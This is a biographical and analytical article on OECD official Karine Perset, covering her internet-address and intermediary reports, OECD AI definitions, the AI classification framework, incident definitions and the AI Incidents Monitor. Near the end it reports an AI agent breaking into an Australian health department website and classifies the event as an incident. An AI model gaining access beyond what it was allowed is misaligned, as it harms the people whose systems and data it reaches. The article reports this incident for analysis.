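# Karine Perset: OECD career and public statements on AI risk and governance

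## From internet policy to the OECD's AI division

Karine Perset is a Franco-American official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris and the deputy head of its Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. She was writing reports on internet policy for the OECD by 2008, later advised the governments that take part in ICANN (the body that coordinates internet names and addresses), and was working on AI by 2020. Much of her AI work has centred on OECD.AI, an online collection of AI policies, data and analysis that the OECD launched in February 2020. She drafted most of the texts that carry her name as an official working for committees of governments. How far a text reflects her own opinion or the OECD's depends on the kind of document.

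### Who speaks for the OECD

The OECD is a forum where governments compare policies, pool data and agree common standards. It had 30 member countries when Perset wrote her early reports and has 38 today. Perset (2008) said in *The Transition from IPv4 to IPv6*, a talk at an ICANN workshop in Paris, that the OECD had about 200 committees and working parties and that 40,000 senior national officials came to its meetings each year. The permanent staff, known as the Secretariat, draft the reports. Officials from the member countries discuss the drafts in committee and decide whether to release them, a step the OECD calls declassification. Advisory bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and network engineers comment along the way. The engineer Geoff Huston sat on one of these bodies for several years and supplied some of the OECD's economic data. Huston (2013), in *IPv6 at the OECD*,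 called the organisation a "widely referenced and respected source" of such data.

An adopted Recommendation carries the most authority. It is not legally binding, but governments have agreed to its text. The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation, which OECD countries adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them, and the OECD revised the AI Principles in 2024. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the principles state that AI should serve well-being and sustainable development, be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy, and be explainable, robust, secure and safe, with accountability for how it works.

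A staff paper commits governments to much less. The front matter of OECD (2025) shows the usual process. The Secretariat prepared the paper, and two committees, one on digital policy and one on industry, approved and declassified it in November 2025. Such approval allows a paper to be published but does not turn its conclusions into policy, and Perset's 2010 report includes a notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of member countries. Library catalogues are a poor guide to authorship. The forewords to her 2008 and 2010 reports on internet addresses credit her in nearly identical words, but the economics index EconPapers lists the 2008 report under the organisation (OECD's *Internet Address Space* (2008)) and the 2010 report under her name.

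Signed posts on OECD.AI carry the least official authority. Under the site's disclaimer, the opinions in them are "solely those of the authors", so a post by Perset is evidence of what she was willing to say in public but does not commit any government.

### Posts and dates

The OECD's pages show the order of Perset's jobs more clearly than their dates. Her reports from 2008 to 2011 place her in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry but give no job title. *OECD Internet Economy Outlook* (Reynolds, Serra Vallejo and colleagues, 2012) lists her among the drafters from the directorate's Information, Communications and Consumer Policy Division. She also served as counsellor to the head of the directorate, then as adviser to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments put their views to ICANN. The OECD's biographies give no years for either post, and their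 order comes from her speaker's entry for the OECD's 2021 *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*.

In that entry she is an economist and policy analyst who administers OECD.AI and manages ONE AI, the network of outside experts that the OECD set up in 2020 to advise on its analysis. She had presented the organisation's AI work at a webinar on Latin America in November 2020, so she had moved to AI by then. By 2022 she was head of the AI Unit, then part of the Division for Digital Economy Policy, and she still held that post in 2024. AI had its own division by the end of that year. The OECD's *Karine Laurence Perset*, a speaker's page for the December 2024 summit in Serbia of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, lists her as the division's acting head. She kept the acting title until at least September 2025.

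Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. She was previously chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, according to her OECD.AI profile, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. Perset's own profile, *Karine Perset*, now gives her title as deputy head. The GRI Institute's *Karine Perset* still lists her as head of the division and credits her with a key role in developing the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's biographies say only that she oversees analysis, policies and tools in line with the Principles. She has continued to publish as deputy. OECD.AI's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists a 2026 post by her and Anna Pietikäinen on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI under a regulator's supervision.

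### Running out of internet addresses

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. In 2008 almost all devices used a format called IPv4, which provides about 4 billion addresses, and these were running out. In a report on the economics of managing IPv4 and introducing its successor, IPv6, Perset (2008) wrote that 16% of the address space was still unallocated, or 42 of the 256 large blocks into which engineers divide it. She took her forecasts from Huston and another specialist, Tony Hain, whose models differed by only a few months. They predicted that the central pool would be empty by 2010 and that the regional registries that hand out addresses would run short in 2011. These forecasts assumed there would be no rush for the last addresses, but Perset thought a rush was likely.

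IPv6 had been ready since 1998 and has room for 2<sup>128</sup> addresses, but a device with only IPv6 cannot exchange data directly with one that has only IPv4. Networks must either run both side by side for years or wrap and translate traffic between them, and all of these methods use some IPv4 addresses. Perset saw a paradox in this, because operators were unlikely to install IPv6 in volume before IPv4 addresses ran out, and by then newcomers might be unable to get the ones they needed for the changeover.

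Her explanation for the delay is economic. An operator pays for IPv6 upfront but gets most of the benefit only after many others have paid too. In theory, the tipping point comes when connecting one more device costs more over IPv4 than over IPv6. The IPv4 cost includes the rising expense of network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. The market was far from that point. At the Amsterdam exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, IPv6 made up less than 0.1% of the total. Perset also cited a 2005 estimate by the research institute RTI International that the transition would cost about $25 billion in the United States, with users bearing some 92% of it.

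Case studies of Comcast, NTT Communications, Bechtel and Google showed why some firms had moved to IPv6 anyway. Comcast, for instance, managed its cable modems over IPv6, a use that produced very little traffic but was very important to the company.

Perset expected operators to spread NAT more densely, obtain addresses that others had left unused, and deploy IPv6, but she judged only IPv6 sustainable. She argued that dense NAT makes applications harder and more expensive to build, and that the internet might split between regions that adopted IPv6 and regions that stayed on IPv4. She also acknowledged that if the industry grew comfortable with heavy NAT, the argument for also paying for IPv6 would become "much more challenging". The report assumes a wide move to IPv6, so it cannot settle that point.

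She asked governments to raise awareness and ease bottlenecks, to adopt IPv6 in their own networks, and to cooperate in tracking its spread. She did not ask them to compel private operators to adopt it. Her slides for the ICANN workshop read, "Government's role is not about regulation but about working with technical experts and business". Five days before that workshop, more than 40 governments had adopted the Seoul Declaration for the Future of the Internet Economy, which promised to encourage IPv6. According to Perset, the ministerial declaration's passage on addresses was based on the OECD report, a non-binding staff paper.

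### Measuring the transition

In her slides, Perset also asked who could measure the spread of IPv6, how, and with whose money. The engineers' advisory committee, ITAC, similarly asked in its *41st Meeting of the Working Party on Communication* (2009) whether anyone could measure and predict the use of IPv6. It also described conferences where the organisers had temporarily switched off IPv4 to see what still worked.

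In *Internet Addressing*, Perset (2010) gave several indicators instead of a single number. They covered how much of the infrastructure could carry IPv6, how much people used it, and what operators said in surveys about their plans. The results differed widely.

| Indicator | IPv6 share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Installed operating systems able to run IPv6 | over 90% | January 2010 |
| Users whose operating system supports it by default | about 25% | January 2010 |
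| Networks that carry traffic for other networks | 20% | early 2010 |
| All networks | 5.5% | early 2010 |
| The 1,000 top-ranked websites | 1.45% | January 2010 |
| Routes that networks announce to one another | 0.8% | early 2010 |
| Traffic at the Amsterdam exchange | 0.3% | late 2009 |
| Users with a working IPv6 connection, in a Google experiment | 0.25% | September 2009 |

Much of the paper explains why such figures mislead. The 5.5% and the 0.8% both come from routing tables, the lists that network equipment uses to direct data. The average network announced almost ten routes under IPv4 and only 1.3 under IPv6, so counting routes made IPv6 look far rarer than counting networks did. Neither count showed that all of a network's customers could use IPv6. The figure for top websites jumped from 1.45% to 8% between January and March 2010 once the count included Google's sites. Address allocations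 could also mislead. In 2006 Telecom Italia received a block that could in principle serve 268 million customers, under rules that did not require applicants to show they had built anything.

Google, the address registries and the IPv6 Forum, an industry group that promotes the standard, provided much of the data. They wanted IPv6 to succeed, but the data they provided was unfavorable to it. Only 8% of IPv4 addresses remained in March 2010. Perset now expected them to run out in 2012 and found that IPv6 was not spreading fast enough to be ready in time. It had been growing faster than IPv4 since 2007, but from a very low base. She concluded that the 2008 recommendations still stood.

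### Who answers for what users post

Governments mostly agreed on the goal for IPv6, but they agreed much less about internet intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or index what other people put online. The Seoul Declaration had asked the OECD to examine their role. Perset's *The Economic and Social Role of Internet Intermediaries* (2010) defined them and described their business models. Perset and Mantecón-Guillén (2010) wrote up a workshop that the OECD held in Paris that June. The OECD then published the hardest part of the project, on responsibility, as *The Role of Internet Intermediaries in Advancing Public Policy Objectives* (2011).

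The definition covered firms that "bring together or facilitate transactions between third parties on the Internet", as Perset put it at a workshop in Vilnius. These included internet access providers, hosting companies, search engines, e-commerce platforms, payment systems and social platforms. The definition also limited the argument to these firms' responsibility for their users' acts, leaving out the firms' own conduct.

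The 2011 report combines a legal survey with case studies on subjects such as censorship, infected home computers, child abuse images, gambling, copyright and counterfeit goods. Perset prepared it under the guidance of her colleague Dimitri Ypsilanti. The legal section relies on work by the law professor Lilian Edwards, and Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University drafted several of the case studies, so Perset's role included a good deal of coordination. According to the report, most OECD countries had adopted similar rules since about 2000. Under these rules, an intermediary is not liable for content it merely passes on and has no general duty to monitor users. In return, it must meet certain obligations, such as removing material after a valid complaint.

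Copyright owners and police were by then pressing for filtering in advance. In assessing their demands, the report has more data on dollar amounts and case numbers than on effects. Its gambling study examines an American law that required payment companies to stop illegal bets. Their enforcement shrank the market considerably, but they also blocked lawful bets because the law was vague and their systems could detect gambling but not whether it was legal. Perset and her collaborators thought self-regulation was most likely to work where an industry has a shared interest in fixing the problem, can set clear objectives, serves the legitimate needs of consumers and citizens, and produces enforceable rules. They asked governments to weigh the costs and benefits of any new duty and to protect free expression, privacy and due process. They did not propose a single liability rule for every kind of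 harm.

The live captions of the Vilnius workshop, which contain some errors, are a rare record of Perset speaking on the subject. In the Internet Governance Forum's *The Role of Internet Intermediaries in Advancing Public Policy Objectives* (2010), she called the task a "very difficult but critical balancing act", since liability for intermediaries could endanger free speech, privacy, innovation and competition, but without it governments might lose control over illegal material. Edwards said that the original reasons for protecting intermediaries had weakened, since some firms could now filter at scale and earned advertising money from users' content. Marc Berejka of the US Commerce Department replied that the protections had helped American platforms grow and that Washington was very reluctant to change its policy. Perset took no side in her introduction, but she leaned slightly towards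 Berejka's view when she questioned him, observing that unprotected firms could face "basically unlimited" liability, which might harm innovation.

Outside groups also contributed to the drafts. CSISAC, the civil society council that advises the OECD, reported in *New Report from the OECD on Internet Intermediaries* (2010) that it had commented extensively on the first part and on the idea of "best practices".

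The OECD's AI work follows much of the same procedure as these reports. In the intermediaries project, the OECD settled on a definition before debating responsibility, and it has since done the same for AI systems and AI incidents. The IPv6 paper used indicators built from whatever data existed and included a warning about each. AIM, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, relies on news reports, so its data need warnings too. ONE AI brings in outsiders much as the advisory committees did. The conditions for effective self-regulation can also fairly be used to assess the Hiroshima reporting framework, the voluntary questionnaire for AI developers that opened in February 2025. These parallels come from comparing the documents, not from Perset's OECD biographies, and the methods are at least as much the organisation's as hers. Unlike IPv6 adoption, AI policy has no clear end point against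 which to measure progress.

### What the division runs

The division's most visible product is OECD.AI. The *GPAI and OECD.AI Brochure* (2024) lists its contents as national policies and data, a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, material on computing capacity and its environmental effects, and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). Perset's profile lists her in expert groups on compute, incidents, risk and accountability, AI futures, and data and privacy. According to her own profile, Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud heads the division's unit for other new technologies, which covers quantum technologies among other subjects and runs the Global Forum on Technology.

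GPAI joined this structure in 2024. It had been a separate initiative with its own members, although Thomas-Raynaud had headed its secretariat from within the OECD since August 2020. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD announced in New Delhi that they would join forces under the GPAI name. Under the terms in *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), OECD and GPAI countries take part on an equal footing, and others can join if the members agree by consensus. The staff therefore now also serve governments that are not members of the OECD. The stated aims were to include more countries and experts and to cut costs and duplication.

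Perset and her colleague Luis Aranda described the first months of this arrangement in a 2025 post, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. They called the partnership of 44 countries their team's most significant milestone of 2024. Its council first met that December, in Belgrade. The post also covers the revision of the OECD AI Principles in May, the first national AI reviews (of Germany and Egypt), two workshops with the African Union, a partnership with the UN technology envoy's office, and an agreement with the Saudi data authority that would let AIM record incidents reported in Arabic. A pilot tool called AI Recap was meant to help policymakers exchange insights and search the site.

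The figures in the post, 47 blog posts and 1.7 million visitors to OECD.AI during the year, measure activity. Perset and Aranda give no example of a government that changed a law or a decision because of this work. That is normal for a year-end message to supporters, but it makes the post better evidence of the division's activities than of their effects. They write throughout as "we" and "our team", although under the site's disclaimer all opinions are the authors' alone.

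## Defining AI and matching rules to risk

In mid-2020 there was no general law on AI anywhere, and governments were still deciding whether to adapt existing laws or write new ones. In a podcast interview released that July by Emerj (2020), a firm that publishes research on AI in business, Perset argued that governments should agree on principles first. The written version, *The Principles of AI Governance*, mixes her words with summary.

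The argument is that companies sell AI systems across borders and want predictable rules, so governments need to cooperate, much as they did on the internet in the early 2000s. Governments would first agree on what they want AI to do for people and which values it must respect. Each country could then try out its own policies within that framework, and others could copy the ones that work. The OECD AI Principles were meant as the first step, and in 2020 the organisation was already collecting examples for the second.

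Shared principles did not require identical rules. Perset told Emerj that "AI systems that have local impact will require local governance", while those with global impact would need a global response, as some environmental and tax problems do. Local rules matter for self-driving cars, for example. California had opened public roads to tests, but a carmaker that wants to sell in Australia needs data from Australian roads because its system has to recognise kangaroos.

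The distinction is harder to apply to a system with both kinds of effect. Suppose a city's police use face recognition that a foreign company trained on photographs from many countries. The city can decide whether its officers use the system, but it has little control over how the company got the photographs. Perset offered no test for such cases, and Emerj concedes in its summary that there is no single correct answer.

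### Moving slowly, and where

The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, interviewed Perset for *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, which appeared before November 2021. She said that "we should move slowly" in regulating an emerging technology like AI. She argued that rules can constrain a technology too early and too hard, and that overly strict ones can hold back innovations that make it safer, such as tools for detecting bias. She wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with AI and certain enough for companies to rely on, and admitted that certainty was "a significant challenge". These two aims conflict because companies know less about their future duties when rules are easier to change.

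Perset proposed policy experiments in which officials would let companies test AI systems in controlled and transparent settings, evaluate the results, modify the policy, and then expand, shrink or abandon it. She also wanted governance to become stricter as risk rises. She took this idea from Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the British House of Lords and of the OECD's expert network, who had written that regulators must calibrate the risk before they can decide how much control it needs. Perset said a voluntary ethical code may be enough where risk is low, "without a hard compliance mechanism", but governments should require stronger corporate governance, with clear disclosure and compliance mechanisms, where risk is high. She cited Canada's impact assessment for algorithms and Japan's guidelines on explaining AI outputs as useful examples, but thought it too early to call anything best practice.

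An obvious objection is that delaying rules can harm people. If officials run experiments while a biased system turns down loan applicants, the delay hurts those applicants, and the lender may have built its business around the system by the time a rule arrives. Perset was not answering this objection, but her text supports a reply. Dangerous uses would face enforceable duties, so she was not asking governments to move slowly everywhere. An experiment also limits how many people a bad system can reach, and developers must be able to build the bias detector that would have helped the loan applicants.

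This reply works best for uses that people already recognise as dangerous. It is weaker when the harm appears only after millions of people have adopted a system, because officials will probably have classed it as low-risk, and companies have no duty to disclose what goes wrong with low-risk systems. Perset also gave no evidence that voluntary AI codes change what companies do, and she did not apply to AI the conditions for effective self-regulation from her 2011 report on internet intermediaries.

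The EU's AI Act has since provided for policy experiments through regulatory sandboxes, as the Dutch research organisation TNO notes. TNO ran an experiment on machine learning in youth policy with the city of Rotterdam and the Dutch interior ministry, and the ministry used the findings in developing its AI policy. In an article from Universiteit Leiden (2026), the researcher Van Veenstra says that governments cannot ban everything or leave AI unchecked, and should experiment responsibly. She adds that businesses already find the AI Act too complicated, though it has not yet taken full effect.

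### Describing a system before judging it

Anyone who wants rules to rise with risk needs a consistent way to describe AI systems. The OECD's answer was a classification framework, which OECD (2022) published as *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. Perset led its development and drafting. More than 60 outside experts took part, under three co-chairs who included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and the committee on digital policy approved the text in January 2022. The draft that OECD (2021) put out for public comment had four dimensions, and the final version has five:

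- **People & Planet** covers who uses a system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out or challenge a result, and what it does to rights, well-being and jobs.
- **Economic Context** covers the sector, the business model, how widely an organisation has deployed the system, and whether an essential service depends on it.
- **Data & Input** covers where the data come from, who collected them and whether they identify anyone.
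- **AI Model** covers how developers built the model, whether it keeps changing in use and how well people can understand its outputs.
- **Task & Output** covers what the system does and how far it acts without a human.

In the Rathenau interview, Perset listed several AI systems that raise very different policy questions. Two of them, AI that controls the chemical treatment of water and an engine that recommends videos to children, make a useful comparison. The OECD did not classify either one, so the entries below apply its criteria to a typical version of each.

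| Criterion | Water treatment | Videos for children |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Trained plant operators | Children with no training |
| Ability to opt out | Very little for residents | Families can change service |
| Essential service | Yes | No |
| Business model | Often a public service | Often advertising |
| Main data | Readings from sensors | Each child's viewing history |
| Task | Optimising towards a set goal | Personalisation |
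| Human role | Operator may approve or veto a dose | Usually none before a video appears |

A dosing error could harm a whole town within hours, and residents have no other water supply. This suggests a need for safety testing before anyone switches the system on, and for close attention to its autonomy. The framework has four levels of autonomy: a system may only advise, act if a human agrees, act unless a human objects, or act with no human involved. A plant where the operator must approve each dose is at the second level. If the operator can only veto doses, the plant is at the third level, where a distracted operator is a much greater risk because the system doesn't wait for approval.

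A video recommender's risks come from its users' age and the objective its owner chose, not from the loss of an essential service if it fails. A company that depends on advertising has reason to maximise viewing time, and personalisation can keep showing children more of what they have already watched. Testing the software for malfunctions would miss this, because the system may be working as its owner intended. The two systems therefore need different kinds of rules, because their risks differ in kind and not only in degree.

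The framework has no scores or weights, so it can't be used to determine which of the two systems deserves stricter regulation. The drafters left that to later work on risk assessment. They also deferred a common format for reporting incidents, a subject Perset also wrote about in a 2022 article, and left out mitigation and enforcement. They marked 13 of the 37 criteria in the summary table as ones for which objective and consistent information may be missing. One of these is data quality, which a regulator would probably want to know about early on. Even so, Britain's medicines regulator and its health technology assessors were already adapting the framework to sort technologies for review.

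The OECD released the framework on 22 February 2022. Its podcast listing gives the same date for an episode in which Perset discussed the framework with Sebastian Hallensleben, a co-chair of the expert group. The summary in the OECD's *Know Thy AI* (2022) lists unfairness, misinformation and invasion of privacy as the risks to keep in check. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Know Thy AI*, the two guests took questions on the definition of AI, the need for the framework, its structure, the next steps and ethics. Neither summary quotes Perset's answers.

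### What counts as an AI system

The framework used the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, which some researchers had praised early on. Krafft and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that policy documents were more likely than AI researchers to define AI by comparing it with human thinking or behaviour. They wanted a definition that covered current and future technology, that non-experts could follow, and that officials could use for reporting and oversight. They gave the OECD's definition as an example that met all these criteria.

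By 2023 it needed work. Member countries were due to review the AI Principles within five years, but they agreed to update the definition first, and the OECD Council adopted the new text that November. The main changes are these:

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
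| No mention of content | "content" joins the list of outputs |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD gave its reasons for the update in a post, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. A second post, *What is AI?*, adds detail and summarises the explanatory memorandum the OECD released in March 2024 (OECD, 2024).

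A large language model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Nobody writes them down in full, and the model's engineers may not know which ones are implicit in the data. In a simpler case, a self-driving car has a rule to stop at red lights, but its program doesn't state the rule's purpose, which is to prevent accidents. The OECD still holds that every such process starts with a human, so dropping "human-defined" does not suggest that the machine is responsible for itself.

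Inference, in this sense, means computing an output from an input using a model. An image recogniser, for example, runs a picture's pixels through a network of calculations to produce a label. The memorandum also applies the term to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data. The definition covers systems that run on rules written by hand, too. Engineers programmed the legal moves into Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which then found good moves largely by searching ahead.

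The OECD added the word "content" to clarify that the definition covers generative AI, which produces text, images or video. It regards content as technically a subset of the outputs already listed.

**Environments.** Virtual environments are real in the relevant sense, because a system can act in them and receive input from them, but the old contrast between "real" and "virtual" suggested otherwise. The new word, "physical", avoids this problem and matches the language of other international bodies.

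**Adaptiveness.** Some systems, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice, keep changing after release. The old sentence could also be misread to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time.

Adaptiveness has the largest consequences for regulation. If a system changes after a regulator has approved it, the approval may no longer hold. The developer would have to give assurances about every future version, whatever data it receives, which is much harder than testing a system that doesn't change. Automated tests at each update help to some extent, for instance by checking that a system certified as fair has not become biased.

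The OECD wrote that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. Public opinion about what counts as AI also changes. Much of the public no longer thinks of software that reads printed text as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods.

The Digital Government Hub lists the first post on a page for *Karine Perset*, while the Living Library credits only the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The listings are compatible with a joint post but do not show who wrote which passage, so the reasoning is not safe to quote as Perset's own. She did present the new definition under her name, in slides she prepared with her director, Jerry Sheehan. *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024) sets it out phrase by phrase.

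### A shared definition and separate laws

By then Perset had become more urgent about timing. In *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, her slides for a December 2022 talk at the Lisbon Council, Perset (2022) warned that "over- and under-regulation would be problematic" and that the moment to make rules interoperable was now. This shifts the emphasis from "move slowly" but doesn't quite reverse it. A government can take its time over strict duties and still have good reason to agree on terms quickly, because terms are difficult to change once they are in a statute. On 10 November 2023, the same month as the new definition, she spoke at the Paris Peace Forum on a panel called "AI Governance – what is needed?". It covered subjects from public infrastructure to democratic governance, according to the Forum's page for *Karine Perset*, which does not report what she said.

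With a common definition, a company that sells a hiring tool in two countries can settle once whether the tool counts as AI. Regulators can compare their registers of AI systems and exchange incident reports that cover the same kinds of systems. The OECD argued similarly when it introduced the classification framework, saying that governments should work together on minimum standards for data and transparency because AI crosses borders.

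The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI as software made with any of a list of techniques, from machine learning to statistics and search. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* objects that the list covered almost every computer program. In the final Act, lawmakers defined AI by what a system does, in terms very close to the OECD's. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, and traced most official definitions back to the OECD. They describe the OECD and the EU as influencing each other. The OECD had said it wanted its update to align with work in the EU and Japan, and the Commission's draft included "content" two years before the OECD added it.

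The Act's definition still differs slightly from the OECD's. It describes systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had dropped as ambiguous. It also says that a system "may exhibit" adaptiveness, which makes it clearer that a system can count as AI even if it never changes.

Governments that agree on what AI is can still regulate it differently. The EU's AI Act sorts uses into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk and sets legal obligations according to the level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted its definition from the OECD's and also drew on the OECD's 2022 classification, but for a risk management framework that companies follow voluntarily. The same hiring tool can therefore count as an AI system under both texts, while only the AI Act imposes binding duties on it. The OECD left this open intentionally, writing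 that the definition does not deal with liability or pre-empt any country's choices, and that regulators may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular use.

Sun and colleagues find a more awkward gap in the distinction between an AI system and the AI model inside it. This distinction matters legally because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers separate duties. In the OECD's 2019 work, a model represented the system's surroundings, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. The 2022 framework, which Perset's team drafted, put both under the label "AI model" and combined other elements for simplicity. By 2024 the OECD was using "model" to mean a component, a representation and almost any function from inputs to outputs.

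The line between an AI model and an AI system can affect who is held legally responsible for the output. A court convicted the developers of the Chinese chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material, finding that the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce the material. Had the line been vaguer, the court might have blamed the model's maker. Sun and colleagues propose to limit "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and to use "system" for the model plus everything around it, including the interface.

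Their criticism of the 2022 text is convincing if the text is used as a source for law, but it matters less if officials use it as a checklist, which is what the drafters set out to write. The OECD has itself acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". But Perset's case for interoperability depends on other people reusing the OECD's terms, and lawmakers who reuse them need more precision than a checklist requires.

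## Defining and tracking AI incidents

Governments cannot make rules stricter for riskier uses of AI unless they know which uses cause harm. In *Tracking AI incidents can help protect citizens from the risks of AI*, Perset (2022) argued that governments needed facts about this harm and where it was occurring. She wrote the short article for a British business website as head of OECD.AI. Her examples were algorithms that discriminate, systems that influence how people vote, and self-driving vehicles that had caused fatal accidents. She wrote that heavy regulation "could be hard to enforce and stifle innovation", while light control could let risks continue and even worsen some situations.

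Perset compared AI to the climate, as a problem that no country or company can handle alone, and concluded that national policies must be interoperable. But governments were "having a hard time agreeing on what constitutes an AI incident", and she called agreement on this an important first step. Incident data can only partly settle the question she raised, because they may show where light rules are failing but provide little evidence about products that are never built because of heavy rules.

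### From a survey of terms to a definition

The OECD had started work on AI incidents by March 2022, when it discussed a possible incident tracker with companies in Singapore. That November the Secretariat showed member governments an early working definition that covered events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. An expert group on incidents followed in January 2023, with co-chairs from the European Commission, two US government bodies and a Slovenian research institute.

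In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023), Perset, Aranda and colleagues surveyed the terms used in existing laws and technical standards. Nearly every definition of an incident was based on harm, but some covered only actual harm and others included potential harm. They wanted a definition clear enough to classify similar events consistently, flexible enough for both voluntary and mandatory reporting, and compatible with existing reporting in aviation, cybersecurity and product safety. The foreword lists Perset first among four writers, but the acknowledgements credit Luis Aranda and Orsolya Dobe with leading the drafting, so Perset probably contributed less to this paper than to the two that followed.

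She and Aranda led the next one together, and the OECD's digital policy committee approved it in March 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, treat an event, or a series of events, as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must belong to at least one of four categories:

| Category of harm | What it also covers |
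|---|---|
| (a) Injury or harm to people's health | Psychological harm |
| (b) Disruption of critical infrastructure | In some countries, financial and electoral systems |
| (c) Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Harm to a person's reputation, hate speech, disinformation |
| (d) Harm to property, communities or the environment | Financial losses, harm to an organisation's reputation |

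The wording draws on the definition of a serious incident in the draft EU AI Act. It is much broader than the 2022 version. Deliberate misuse counts, and training a model on copyrighted material can count even before anyone has used the model.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms, whereas an incident has already caused harm. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist because its software failed to detect her, that is an incident, but if she jumps clear, it is a hazard, because Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. They also define a serious incident, which involves death or comparably grave harm, and an AI disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. Each country can decide which of these events to cover and what it considers serious.

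The word "plausibly" has no defined probability, so the threshold for a hazard is vague. Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents, which makes the category very broad. They also wrote a post for OECD.AI that May. According to the OECD's listing, its theme was that complete and accurate definitions should capture all aspects of harm.

Other researchers define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, and notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. Experts from 12 countries, including some from the OECD, met in London that December and still found the definitions inconsistent. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, they saw tensions over near misses, deliberate misuse, and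 diffuse harms such as job losses from automation. Perset and Aranda had taken a clear position on the first two but not on the third.

### The definitions applied to a breach in Australia

According to a record in the OECD's *AIM*, which collects incidents from news reports, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's health department in June 2026. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator in response. The interpretation below uses the 2024 definitions, but it is not Perset's or Aranda's.

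An AI system was clearly in use, and it doesn't matter whether anyone intended the breach. The harm is harder to identify. There is no record of injury or interrupted health services, so categories (a) and (b) probably don't apply. Category (c) fits if the agent reached personal health records in breach of privacy law. If it reached none, there is still category (d), because investigating a breach costs money and the publicity may damage the department's reputation. The event is probably an incident, though nothing in the record is grave enough to make it a serious one. It would be a hazard only if the agent had caused no loss and breached no one's rights.

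On this reading, category (d) is broad. Nearly any security failure that becomes public will damage some organisation's finances or reputation, so few such failures will still count only as hazards once the press has reported them.

### How AIM turns news into records

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) in the same week as the 2023 stocktaking paper. Perset and her co-authors described AIM as a "reality check" on whether the definition worked for real events. In its launch post, the OECD called incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". The expert group developed AIM as an OECD product, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and it does not carry Perset's byline.

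Since November 2024 it has worked in five steps, which the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
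3. The models then sort each article separately by its text, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by highly ranked news outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new record.

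AIM adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event.

The Australian breach happened in June, but the OECD's record of it is dated 10 November and has a title about Australia's new AI regulator. A chart of incidents by date that used this record would show the breach five months late. AIM labels the breach an incident, with harm to the public interest and to reputation.

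### What the counts measure

The OECD's *AIM* held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in the first week of December 2026, up from about 18,935 on 12 November, or roughly 30 new records a day. The OECD's description of the method gives two different daily averages, 10 and 30. The lower one may be out of date, since Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the 2025 average at about 330 a month, or 11 a day. If so, AIM now adds records nearly three times as fast as it did in 2025. Some of the growth could also come from older events, which the OECD is still re-sorting with the current method.

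The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so much of the rise may reflect the growth of AI coverage in general rather than a tripling of the harm AI causes. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because growing coverage of product launches and share prices can lower it even while injuries increase.

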